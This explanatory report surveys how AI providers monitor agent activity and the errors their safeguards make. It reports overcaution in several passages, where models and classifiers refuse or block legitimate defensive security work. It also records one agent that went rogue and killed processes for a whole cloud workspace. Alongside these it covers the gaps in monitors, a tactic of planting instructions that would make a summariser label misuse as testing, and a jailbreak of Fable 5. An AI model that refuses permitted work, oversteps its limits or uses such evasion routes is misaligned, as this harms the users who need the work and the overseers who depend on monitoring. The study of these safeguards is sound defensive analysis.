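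A probe works on the activations of the model it was trained for, so the provider needs another probe or a text classifier to monitor the replacement model.

The provider must decide whether to tell the user about the change. An unexplained drop in quality looks like a fault in the product, and a developer may spend hours looking for the cause. A notice helps that developer, but an attacker who sees it learns that a classifier fired and can more easily find a wording that passes. Security researchers, some of whom already complain that their work is wrongly blocked, would have good reason to want the notice.

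There is little evidence on how well fallback to a weaker model works. Cunningham and colleagues measured how often their system refused. Kramár and colleagues measured whether the classifier was right, but did not settle what the provider should do next. A fair test must measure how much help attackers still got from the weaker model and how many legitimate tasks failed because of the switch.

### Internal and external monitoring at OpenAI

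OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers of protection: monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI applies them during research, deployment to its own employees, and deployment to customers. During training it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident in the model's alignment. As a model gains wider access, alignment and controls built into the surrounding system become more important.

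Coverage also differs between the stages. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but outside the company it says only that it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings, and it gives no percentage for external traffic. The internal coverage is fairly new. In August 2026, OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not covered everything that used tools.

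OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, describes the internal monitoring system in more detail. It is a cascade whose stages OpenAI numbers from 0 to 3:

- **Layer 0** uses activation probes. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, even at the price of many false alarms.
- **Layer 1** is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its tool calls. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
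- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent that can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. A security version looks for cases that need intervention, and an alignment version looks for behaviour worth studying.
- **Layer 3**, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. This sample can reveal kinds of misconduct that the probes don't recognise and help estimate roughly how much they miss. Three real cases in the sample, for example, would suggest about 60 in all the unflagged traffic. Traffic from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the most advanced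 reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, goes straight to the reviewing model. The model checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

This system mainly guards against overreach. In internal deployment, where employees may give a model access to company code and messages, the monitors check for attempts to bypass security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post.

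OpenAI also tracks how the number of flags from its monitors changes during training and uses the results when deciding whether to continue a run, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

OpenAI has two advantages when it monitors its own agents that it lacks when an agent runs on a customer's computer. It controls the machines, so it can compare what an agent reported with what the network recorded. It can also stop the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

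Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the October post, notes that OpenAI applies the internal system to part of its external use, with adjustments. Some adjustment is unavoidable because, although a reviewing model can still judge a customer's transcript, a check against network records works only where OpenAI runs the environment.

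## How activity is reviewed across sessions and accounts

Besides checking traffic during a session, providers review activity afterwards, over days or weeks and sometimes over thousands of accounts.

### Why counting flags is not enough

According to Sumers and colleagues, the usual way to find harmful accounts is to combine the results for single exchanges into a measure such as the violation rate, which is the share of an account's exchanges that appear to break the rules. This works for a user who keeps asking for malware, but not for a click farm whose 400 clicks each look harmless. The click farm has a violation rate of zero, the same as a developer who tests buttons all day, so a threshold low enough to flag one would flag both.

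Counting flags doesn't help find harms that nobody listed in advance, because the classifiers may never flag them. Staff can't read all the unflagged traffic to look for such harms because there is far too much of it, and reading it would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives more examples of risks that may become visible only over several interactions. Some users probe the safeguards repeatedly or disguise a threat as routine research. An agent may also overreach by continuing to work after its user has told it to stop, even if each later action is a sensible step in the original task.

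### Hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic's answer for computer use was to have a model write about the activity instead of scoring it. The method, hierarchical summarisation, has four steps:

1. A model reads one exchange in full, which can mean hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
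2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the account. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative exchanges.
3. The model assigns the reported activity to a harm tier. Its instructions define the tiers and give examples of each, but also tell it to flag clearly harmful activity that the examples don't cover. The tier determines which reports go to a person.
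4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the account's other exchanges. A confirmed violation can lead to a warning or a ban.

Summarizing each exchange first lets Claude review many of them together. For example, 400 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each add up to 40 million tokens, far more than Claude could read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each would total 120,000 tokens.

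An invented case shows how this could expose a click farm. The first few summaries might look like this:

| Exchange | Summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks Claude to open a recipe site and click the mattress advertisement. The advertiser's site opens. The user gives no reason. |
| 2 | The user asks Claude to clear the browser's cookies and return to the recipe site. Claude does so. |
| 3 | The user asks Claude to click the mattress advertisement. The advertiser's site opens and Claude closes it. |

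None of these would justify a ban. But the report on the whole account might show that in 380 of its 400 exchanges the agent clicked advertisements on the same six sites, that it cleared its cookies between clicks, and that the user never asked whether a page worked. A report on a developer's account would instead show clicks on many kinds of buttons on one site and questions about the ones that failed.

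The reviewer then checks the report against the traffic. The cited exchanges show whether the agent clicked on advertisements, but the model that wrote the report chose them and may have picked the worst ones. The reviewer therefore uses a random sample to check the claim about the whole account. If the report is right, about 19 of 20 randomly chosen exchanges should belong to the scheme, and finding only two would mean the report exaggerated the scheme's share of the account's activity.

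The method depends heavily on the first summary. If that summary mentions only "a button on a web page", the model that writes the report cannot identify the button as an advertisement. An attacker might also plant instructions for the summarising model to describe the activity as software testing. Anthropic keeps the exact prompt for the summaries secret to make such attacks harder.

### Validation and findings

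Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries with the original exchanges, some from red-teaming and some from real use. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (nothing invented) and for completeness. For accuracy, 96 percent of the summaries received at least a "Mostly", which Anthropic considered good enough to judge harm, and 98 percent were sufficiently complete. Sumers and colleagues do not give the sample size.

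At that rate, a report based on 400 summaries would draw on about 16 that were not accurate enough. Scattered errors would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because the other 384 summaries would still show the pattern. They matter more when the harm lies in one exchange, such as a single dangerous purchase. The errors may also be systematic, since a model that mistakes one advertisement for a test page will probably make the same mistake with the next 379.

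A ban depends on the verdict on the whole account, and much less evidence has been published on how accurate that verdict is. Anthropic measured the precision and recall of this classification and adjusted the prompt to improve them, but it published neither figure. It says only that the reports were "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". The recall figure could also be too high, because Anthropic compared the classifications with the judgements of reviewers who opened the original exchanges only if the report already suggested a violation. If a report had described a click farm as software testing, the reviewer would probably have closed the case, and the comparison would have counted the classification as correct. Academic researchers have since tested summarisation in controlled experiments, where the right answers are known.

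Excluding known red-teamers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic did not report finding a click farm. Claude regularly refused requests that broke the usage policy, and Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards were largely effective.

The system also flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover. This is the best evidence that the method can find unlisted harms. But since Anthropic describes the spam as the most harmful behaviour outside red-teaming, these attempts probably came from testers. Buying explosives is also easy to classify as harmful, so the case is weak evidence that the method can find subtler harms.

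These results are dated because they come from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, when few people used the computer use feature and the model was bad at it. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity, where a reviewer has to tell an attack from an authorised test.

### Clio and patterns over many accounts

Hierarchical summarisation usually covers only one account. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a second Anthropic system that finds similar conversations across accounts. A model first describes each conversation in a few words, for instance by its topic. Software then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups descriptions with similar embeddings into clusters. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes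 a title and summary for it. Analysts can browse the clusters on a map without reading the conversations. The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to the web page that introduced it (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio is cheap enough to run on a lot of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 to process 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

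When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it discards clusters that come from too few accounts or contain private information. It drops both protections when it uses Clio for safety, because it wants to find the people responsible for misuse. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to the accounts in it.

This version of Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's usage policy, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. The wording in several of these schemes varied enough to escape a search for matching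 text, but Clio grouped the conversations by meaning.

Each system can catch misuse that the other misses. If the click farm used 200 accounts for 20 clicks each, hierarchical summarisation would produce 200 fairly unremarkable reports, whereas Clio might show a cluster of 4,000 clicks on the same advertisements. But Clio cannot pick out a single extreme case, such as one user who tries to buy explosives, because it only finds patterns that many conversations share.

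A cluster is also weak evidence against any one account in it. Honest developers test advertisements too, so some of their conversations would fall in the same cluster as the click farm's. Anthropic says it doesn't act automatically on clusters alone. Its staff investigate the accounts first, which takes longer but makes it less likely that an innocent developer is penalized.

Anthropic ran Clio on computer use after the feature launched in October 2024. Claude first identified conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio then grouped a large sample of them. Anthropic used the results to improve its safeguards and to act against accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not report what the clusters contained or how many accounts were involved.

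Clio can also show where the classifiers for single exchanges go wrong. The researchers had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because Claude's ratings are the reference, the comparison would not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

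### Linking accounts that belong together

Similar conversations may come from one operator with many accounts or from many people with similar needs. For example, thousands of customers who install the same open-source agent will send almost identical instructions. A provider needs evidence about the accounts themselves to tell these cases apart.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 16 million exchanges, many of them aimed at Claude's abilities as an agent. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy developer.

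Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A bank might well write the same instruction, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In the DeepSeek case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

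These clues differ in strength. A shared payment card is hard to explain innocently when the account holders claim to be strangers, but a shared IP address may only mean that they work in the same office or use the same commercial proxy. The operators also try to make coordination harder to detect. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts, but gives no error rates for them.

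An agent's work can be harder to disguise than the account it runs on. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes influence operations whose operators hid their identities with foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that masked their IP addresses, but reused instruction files almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. Another group, which Anthropic describes as Chinese-speaking spies, saved target lists and stolen passwords so that its agents could resume an attack in a later session. The provider normally receives the contents of such files when an agent reads them, so repeated text may link sessions even if the operator has changed accounts.

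In September 2026, OpenAI said it had made its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra better at using context from other conversations. When OpenAI's automated systems flag possible violence, human reviewers can consider the user's behaviour over time as well as the flagged exchange.

OpenAI also acts against groups of accounts. In August it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October it banned clusters of accounts it had traced to influence operations in Russia and Iran. It did not disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

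Reviews like these need a record of earlier activity, and some business customers don't allow a provider to keep one. OpenAI's existing systems for such customers could evaluate only one interaction at a time. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores or encrypts, while OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that call for more context, but does not explain in the announcement whether the system can compare content from different customers. If it cannot, the system could still miss a scheme spread across several customers.

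### Stolen keys

All these methods become less reliable when the account holder is not the person using the account. Customers identify themselves to an API with a key, a secret string of characters, and anyone who steals the key can send requests in the owner's name. Anthropic's September report describes thieves who took keys from its customers' systems. One used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys, using software that switched between keys so that the malicious requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

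A report on such an account combines two people's activity as if it came from one person. If a shop's customer-service agent makes 380 exchanges and a thief makes 20, the breakdown by type of activity may well reveal the attack but not who was responsible, because the thief's work looks like an unusual new project by the shop. Closing the account would take the shop's service offline, whereas replacing the stolen key would stop only the thief.

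A sudden change in an account's behaviour may be a sign that its key has been stolen. In 2025, Anthropic said it compared unusual spikes in activity with typical account usage. That might catch a thief who runs a large attack on one small customer's key, but is less likely to catch one who spreads the work thinly over many keys. Clustering could help catch the second kind, since the same attack would appear under the names of several unrelated businesses.

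Some thieves also hold keys from several providers. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, which gave access to models from more than one company. The attacker then used them to continue the attack on the vendor and to pursue unrelated targets. If an attacker splits a job between providers, each provider has only part of the evidence, however well it links its own accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators from its distillation investigations with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help them recognise the same operator.

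## How many flags turn out to be false

When harm is rare, most flags are false even with a good classifier. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A second classifier rechecks the flagged sessions and keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones.

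| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The second classifier makes a flag about 16 times as likely to be right, but it misses nine more cases. Six out of seven remaining flags are still false.

For the general formula, call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N sessions, N·b are harmful, and the classifier flags N·b·r of those. It also flags N·(1 − b)·f of the harmless ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

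```
precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)
```

When harmful sessions are rare, lowering the false positive rate f can improve precision far more than raising the detection rate r. Catching every harmful session would raise the first classifier's precision only from 0.9 to 1 percent. Flagging only 0.1 percent of harmless sessions would instead raise it to about 8 percent. For half of its flags to be right, the classifier could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

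### When a flag justifies action

A provider doesn't need to be sure that a session is harmful before it does something about it. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, C_false the cost of acting against a harmless one, and C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

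```
p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

The costs below are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve every response.

| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to review the session | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Block one action | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Ban the account | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

The threshold for a ban is so high because a mistaken ban can close a business, even though a correct one also prevents later harm. A needless review wastes only a few minutes of staff time. By these thresholds, the 14 percent precision after the second classifier would justify a review or a block but is far too low for a ban. The first classifier's precision, 0.9 percent, is slightly too low even for a review. The 14 percent is an average, though, and a well-calibrated score might give one flagged session a 2 percent chance of being correctly flagged and another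 an 80 percent chance.

C_miss should include only the harm that the response would have prevented. If a thief can get the same help from another model, blocking the request prevents little harm.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 with unusually strict safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

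The same post shows that the consequences of a miss can be worse for a provider than the harm itself. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the extra help to an attacker was small. But the US government imposed export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

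### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose an automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 45 percent chance (0.996²⁰⁰) of finishing without a false block, so 55 percent of such tasks are blocked at least once. To reduce that to 5 percent, the provider would have to cut the error rate to about 0.026 percent, or one harmless action in 3,900.

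In practice a few projects, such as those full of password-handling code, may suffer most of the false blocks.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a weaker model. If one harmless request in 1,000 raises a flag, a developer who sends 5,000 requests a month will collect about five flags, while someone who sends 50 will probably collect none. A limit on the number of flags per account therefore mostly catches heavy users unless the provider adjusts for volume.

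Long tasks also give the monitor more chances to detect harm. If it has a 10 percent chance of catching each click in a click farm, and the chances are again independent, it has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 clicks. It gets only one chance when the harm takes a single command, such as one that deletes a shop's orders.

### Harm that nobody flagged

A provider can estimate a classifier's precision by reviewing flagged sessions, but it can't learn from them how many harmful sessions the classifier missed. In the invented example, the first classifier leaves ten harmful sessions among 989,911 unflagged ones. To count them, the provider would have to look through the unflagged sessions.

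Even a large random sample may not help much. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged sessions would find no harm about 90 percent of the time. That result would be only weak reassurance, because at 95 percent confidence it is compatible with up to about 300 missed cases. The reviewer would also have to be extremely accurate, since mistaking one harmless session in 1,000 for a harmful one would produce about ten false findings of harm in the sample.

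The provider is more likely to find harm that the classifier missed if it samples more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold. But a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise will get a low score, so some of the sample still has to be random.

### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake, a cloud data company, published one of the few reviews of what flagged agent sessions contained. Its detector reconstructs the order of an agent's requests, actions and results, and looks mainly for users who direct agents to do harm on computer systems. Reviewers went through 610 flagged sessions from inside the company:

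| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases were harmful, precision would be 8 percent. Most of the false flags came from work that resembles an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The confirmed cases included misuse and overreach, and some were attempts that other controls had already blocked.

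These results fit the theory, but they don't give a false positive rate, because Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined to find the 610. They also don't show how much the detector missed. Snowflake warns against treating them as a measure of accuracy in production, since the detector selected the sample and the reviewers used a conservative standard.

Another version of the post omits the 610 sessions and reports Snowflake's test of a two-stage detector on about 12,000 agent trajectories (the sequences of actions in a task) from ordinary engineering staff. The detector flagged three people. One had an agent that had gone rogue and terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were developing software in a way that resembled mapping a network. One out of three is much better than 21 out of 610, but three flags are too few to estimate precision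 reliably.

Snowflake also ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from its security testers. The first assessment found risky activity by every tester, but the detector issued no alerts after it took into account what each tester had permission to do. An employer can supply that information because it knows its employees' roles, while a model provider usually can't. Accounting for permissions could also hide a tester who abuses the job.

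In production, Snowflake's detector examines about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them, or fewer than about 36, which a small team could read. For the trial, Snowflake had three reasoning models check every trajectory, flagged or not, and sent disagreements to people. Checking unflagged trajectories is the right way to look for missed harm, but Snowflake hasn't published how much it found. The company plans to sell the detector as a feature of its Cortex AI Gateway, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

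### Bans and appeals

Model providers publish little about how many of their flags are right, but Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest figures, which cover January to June 2026. Anthropic (2025) gives the counts for late 2024, and No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who object to account bans, reproduces the counts for late 2025.

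| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. These figures aren't enough to establish that Anthropic's classifiers got worse.

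Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms of service, and being created in a country it doesn't serve. The published totals don't separate these reasons, and a ban based on country isn't evidence of how well a classifier detects cyberattacks.

Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic examined, including those it left alone. Reversals come only from appeals, and the number of people who appealed was only about 3.5 percent of the number who lost their accounts. Those who appealed may differ from the rest, since an innocent user may not bother to appeal, while a fraudster with nothing to lose may try anyway. Reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban or reverse a correct one.

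The number of wrongful bans is very uncertain. The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37 percent of the bans, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If wrongful bans were as common among users who didn't appeal as reversals were among those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. Neither assumption is plausible, and the published figures don't show where the true number falls between the two estimates. They also exclude requests that were blocked or switched to a weaker model without leading to a ban.

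### Security researchers whose work was blocked

False positives are easiest to document in security work, where defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, studied 2,390 requests to language models from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2 percent overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

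| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the student explained that the work was defensive. Campbell measured refusals by the models themselves. A separate classifier could do better or worse, but it would have to process requests with the same vocabulary.

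OpenAI began sending suspicious requests to a weaker model in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it considered highly capable at cyberattacks. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". On 12 February, a developer noticed that the model suddenly became slower and seemed different. The developer's logs in *Ask HN* (2026) showed that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. This happened again after the developer verified their identity with OpenAI. At the time, the company was still adding rerouting notices to its products.

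Some of the later complaints have little to do with security. Vaughan describes an April report from a user who was flagged by OpenAI's classifier while reorganising an interface, and another from someone optimising a machine-learning model for a competition. An OpenAI collaborator thanked the first user and said the report would help tune the classifier. The complaints continued with GPT-5.6, and a July list by Vaughan (2026) includes one from a user who called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive work.

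Anthropic's users had similar problems. On 6 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun blocking security researchers, including Tim Becker, who couldn't resume several sessions where he was developing exploits (working demonstrations of how to attack a flaw). *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block that month after a question about new configuration options for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Claude Code also refused to help a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) analyse a worm that steals credentials from Claude Code's own files.

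Security researcher Matt Suiche told TechCrunch (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026) that just asking Fable 5 for secure code could trigger a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. He suspected that the classifier was reacting to keywords. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Anthropic had warned at launch that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

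These cases show what kinds of work can set off a classifier, but not how often it happens, because people complain about blocked requests and rarely write about the ones that go through. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief says Anthropic puts the false positive rate for Fable 5 at roughly 5 percent and reports a higher rate in testing, but doesn't say what either rate is a percentage of.

### Errors and deliberate restrictions

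Some of these blocks were intentional. After it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
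| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing malware | Allow |

By this standard, blocking Suiche's request for secure code is an error. So is refusing to analyse the worm, although that happened with an earlier model. But a classifier that stops Becker from developing an exploit is working as Anthropic intended, even if his purpose is honest. The developer of the online shop who wants an agent to prove that each security flaw is real would probably be blocked too.

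A classifier could follow its policy perfectly and still block a lot of legitimate work. A reported false positive rate therefore means different things depending on whether it counts flagged requests that the policy allows or flagged requests from people who meant no harm. Better training can reduce the first kind of error, but to reduce the second, the provider has to change the policy or learn more about the user.

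Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research, then withdrew them after a backlash, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce "very few false positives". It apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. This change may well mean more false positives, but users can at least report them.

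### Verified access

Both companies now let security professionals verify their identity so that they are blocked less often. OpenAI announced its programme on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse defensive work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A more capable successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May.

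Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) began with a single level of access and has had three since October:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
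| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The base-rate formula helps explain the design of Anthropic's programme. Suppose harmful sessions are a tenth as common among verified users as in the invented provider's general traffic. The same two classifiers would then have a precision of 1.6 percent instead of 14 percent. With the costs assumed earlier, that is too low to justify a block but still high enough to justify a human review. The programme roughly follows this reasoning, giving verified users fewer blocks in return for data retention and, by default, human review of automated flags.

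Verification is a poor remedy for someone who rarely does security work. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it from making the fix. He objected to verification because it meant sending Anthropic an identity document, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting days for an answer that might be no. Anthropic's own list counts such a repair as benign, so he shouldn't have needed verification.

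Delay matters most during an attack. Writing for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that restrictive models slow down defenders who have to respond in real time. A team that applies only after an intruder has broken in will probably get its answer too late. In *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume says the safeguards are necessary, though he expects attackers to keep finding ways around them.

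Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a member's tier allows. In a September email to one approved user, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected errors and promised to review the reported block. It has not published how many such reports it receives or how many prove correct.

A verified account is also more valuable to a thief, because it unlocks capabilities that an ordinary account lacks. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access no longer permits long-lived keys. Even when the verified person is the one using the account, the provider doesn't know whether that person has permission to attack a particular system. A qualified tester can point an agent at the wrong company's checkout page. OpenAI tells developers in its programme to check each sensitive tool call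 against the approved scope before running it, and to pause for human approval when the case is unclear.

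## How well an automatic check on each action works: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, instead of a person clicking "approve", to check an agent's actions before they run. It guards mainly against overreach, such as deleting more than the user asked for. Anthropic has published the system's design and error rates in unusual detail, and outside researchers have tested it.

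### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97 percent. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many users approve commands out of habit.

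A developer who has to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day stops paying attention to them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Many developers avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every Python command, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI employees who use Codex.

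A sandbox can limit damage without prompting the user for approval, but Anthropic says that a sandbox takes a lot of upkeep and that any task needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise skip the approval prompts.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Release 2.1.283 extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users can still switch to another mode.

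### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that can't change anything, and those that the user has approved in advance | Reading a file, searching code | Run without a check |
| File changes inside the project folder | Editing source code | Run without a check |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere, handing work to another agent | Classifier decides |

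Exempting edits to project files keeps ordinary coding fast. Anthropic argues that developers can review these edits through version control, software that records every change to a project. Auto mode suspends very broad advance approvals, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

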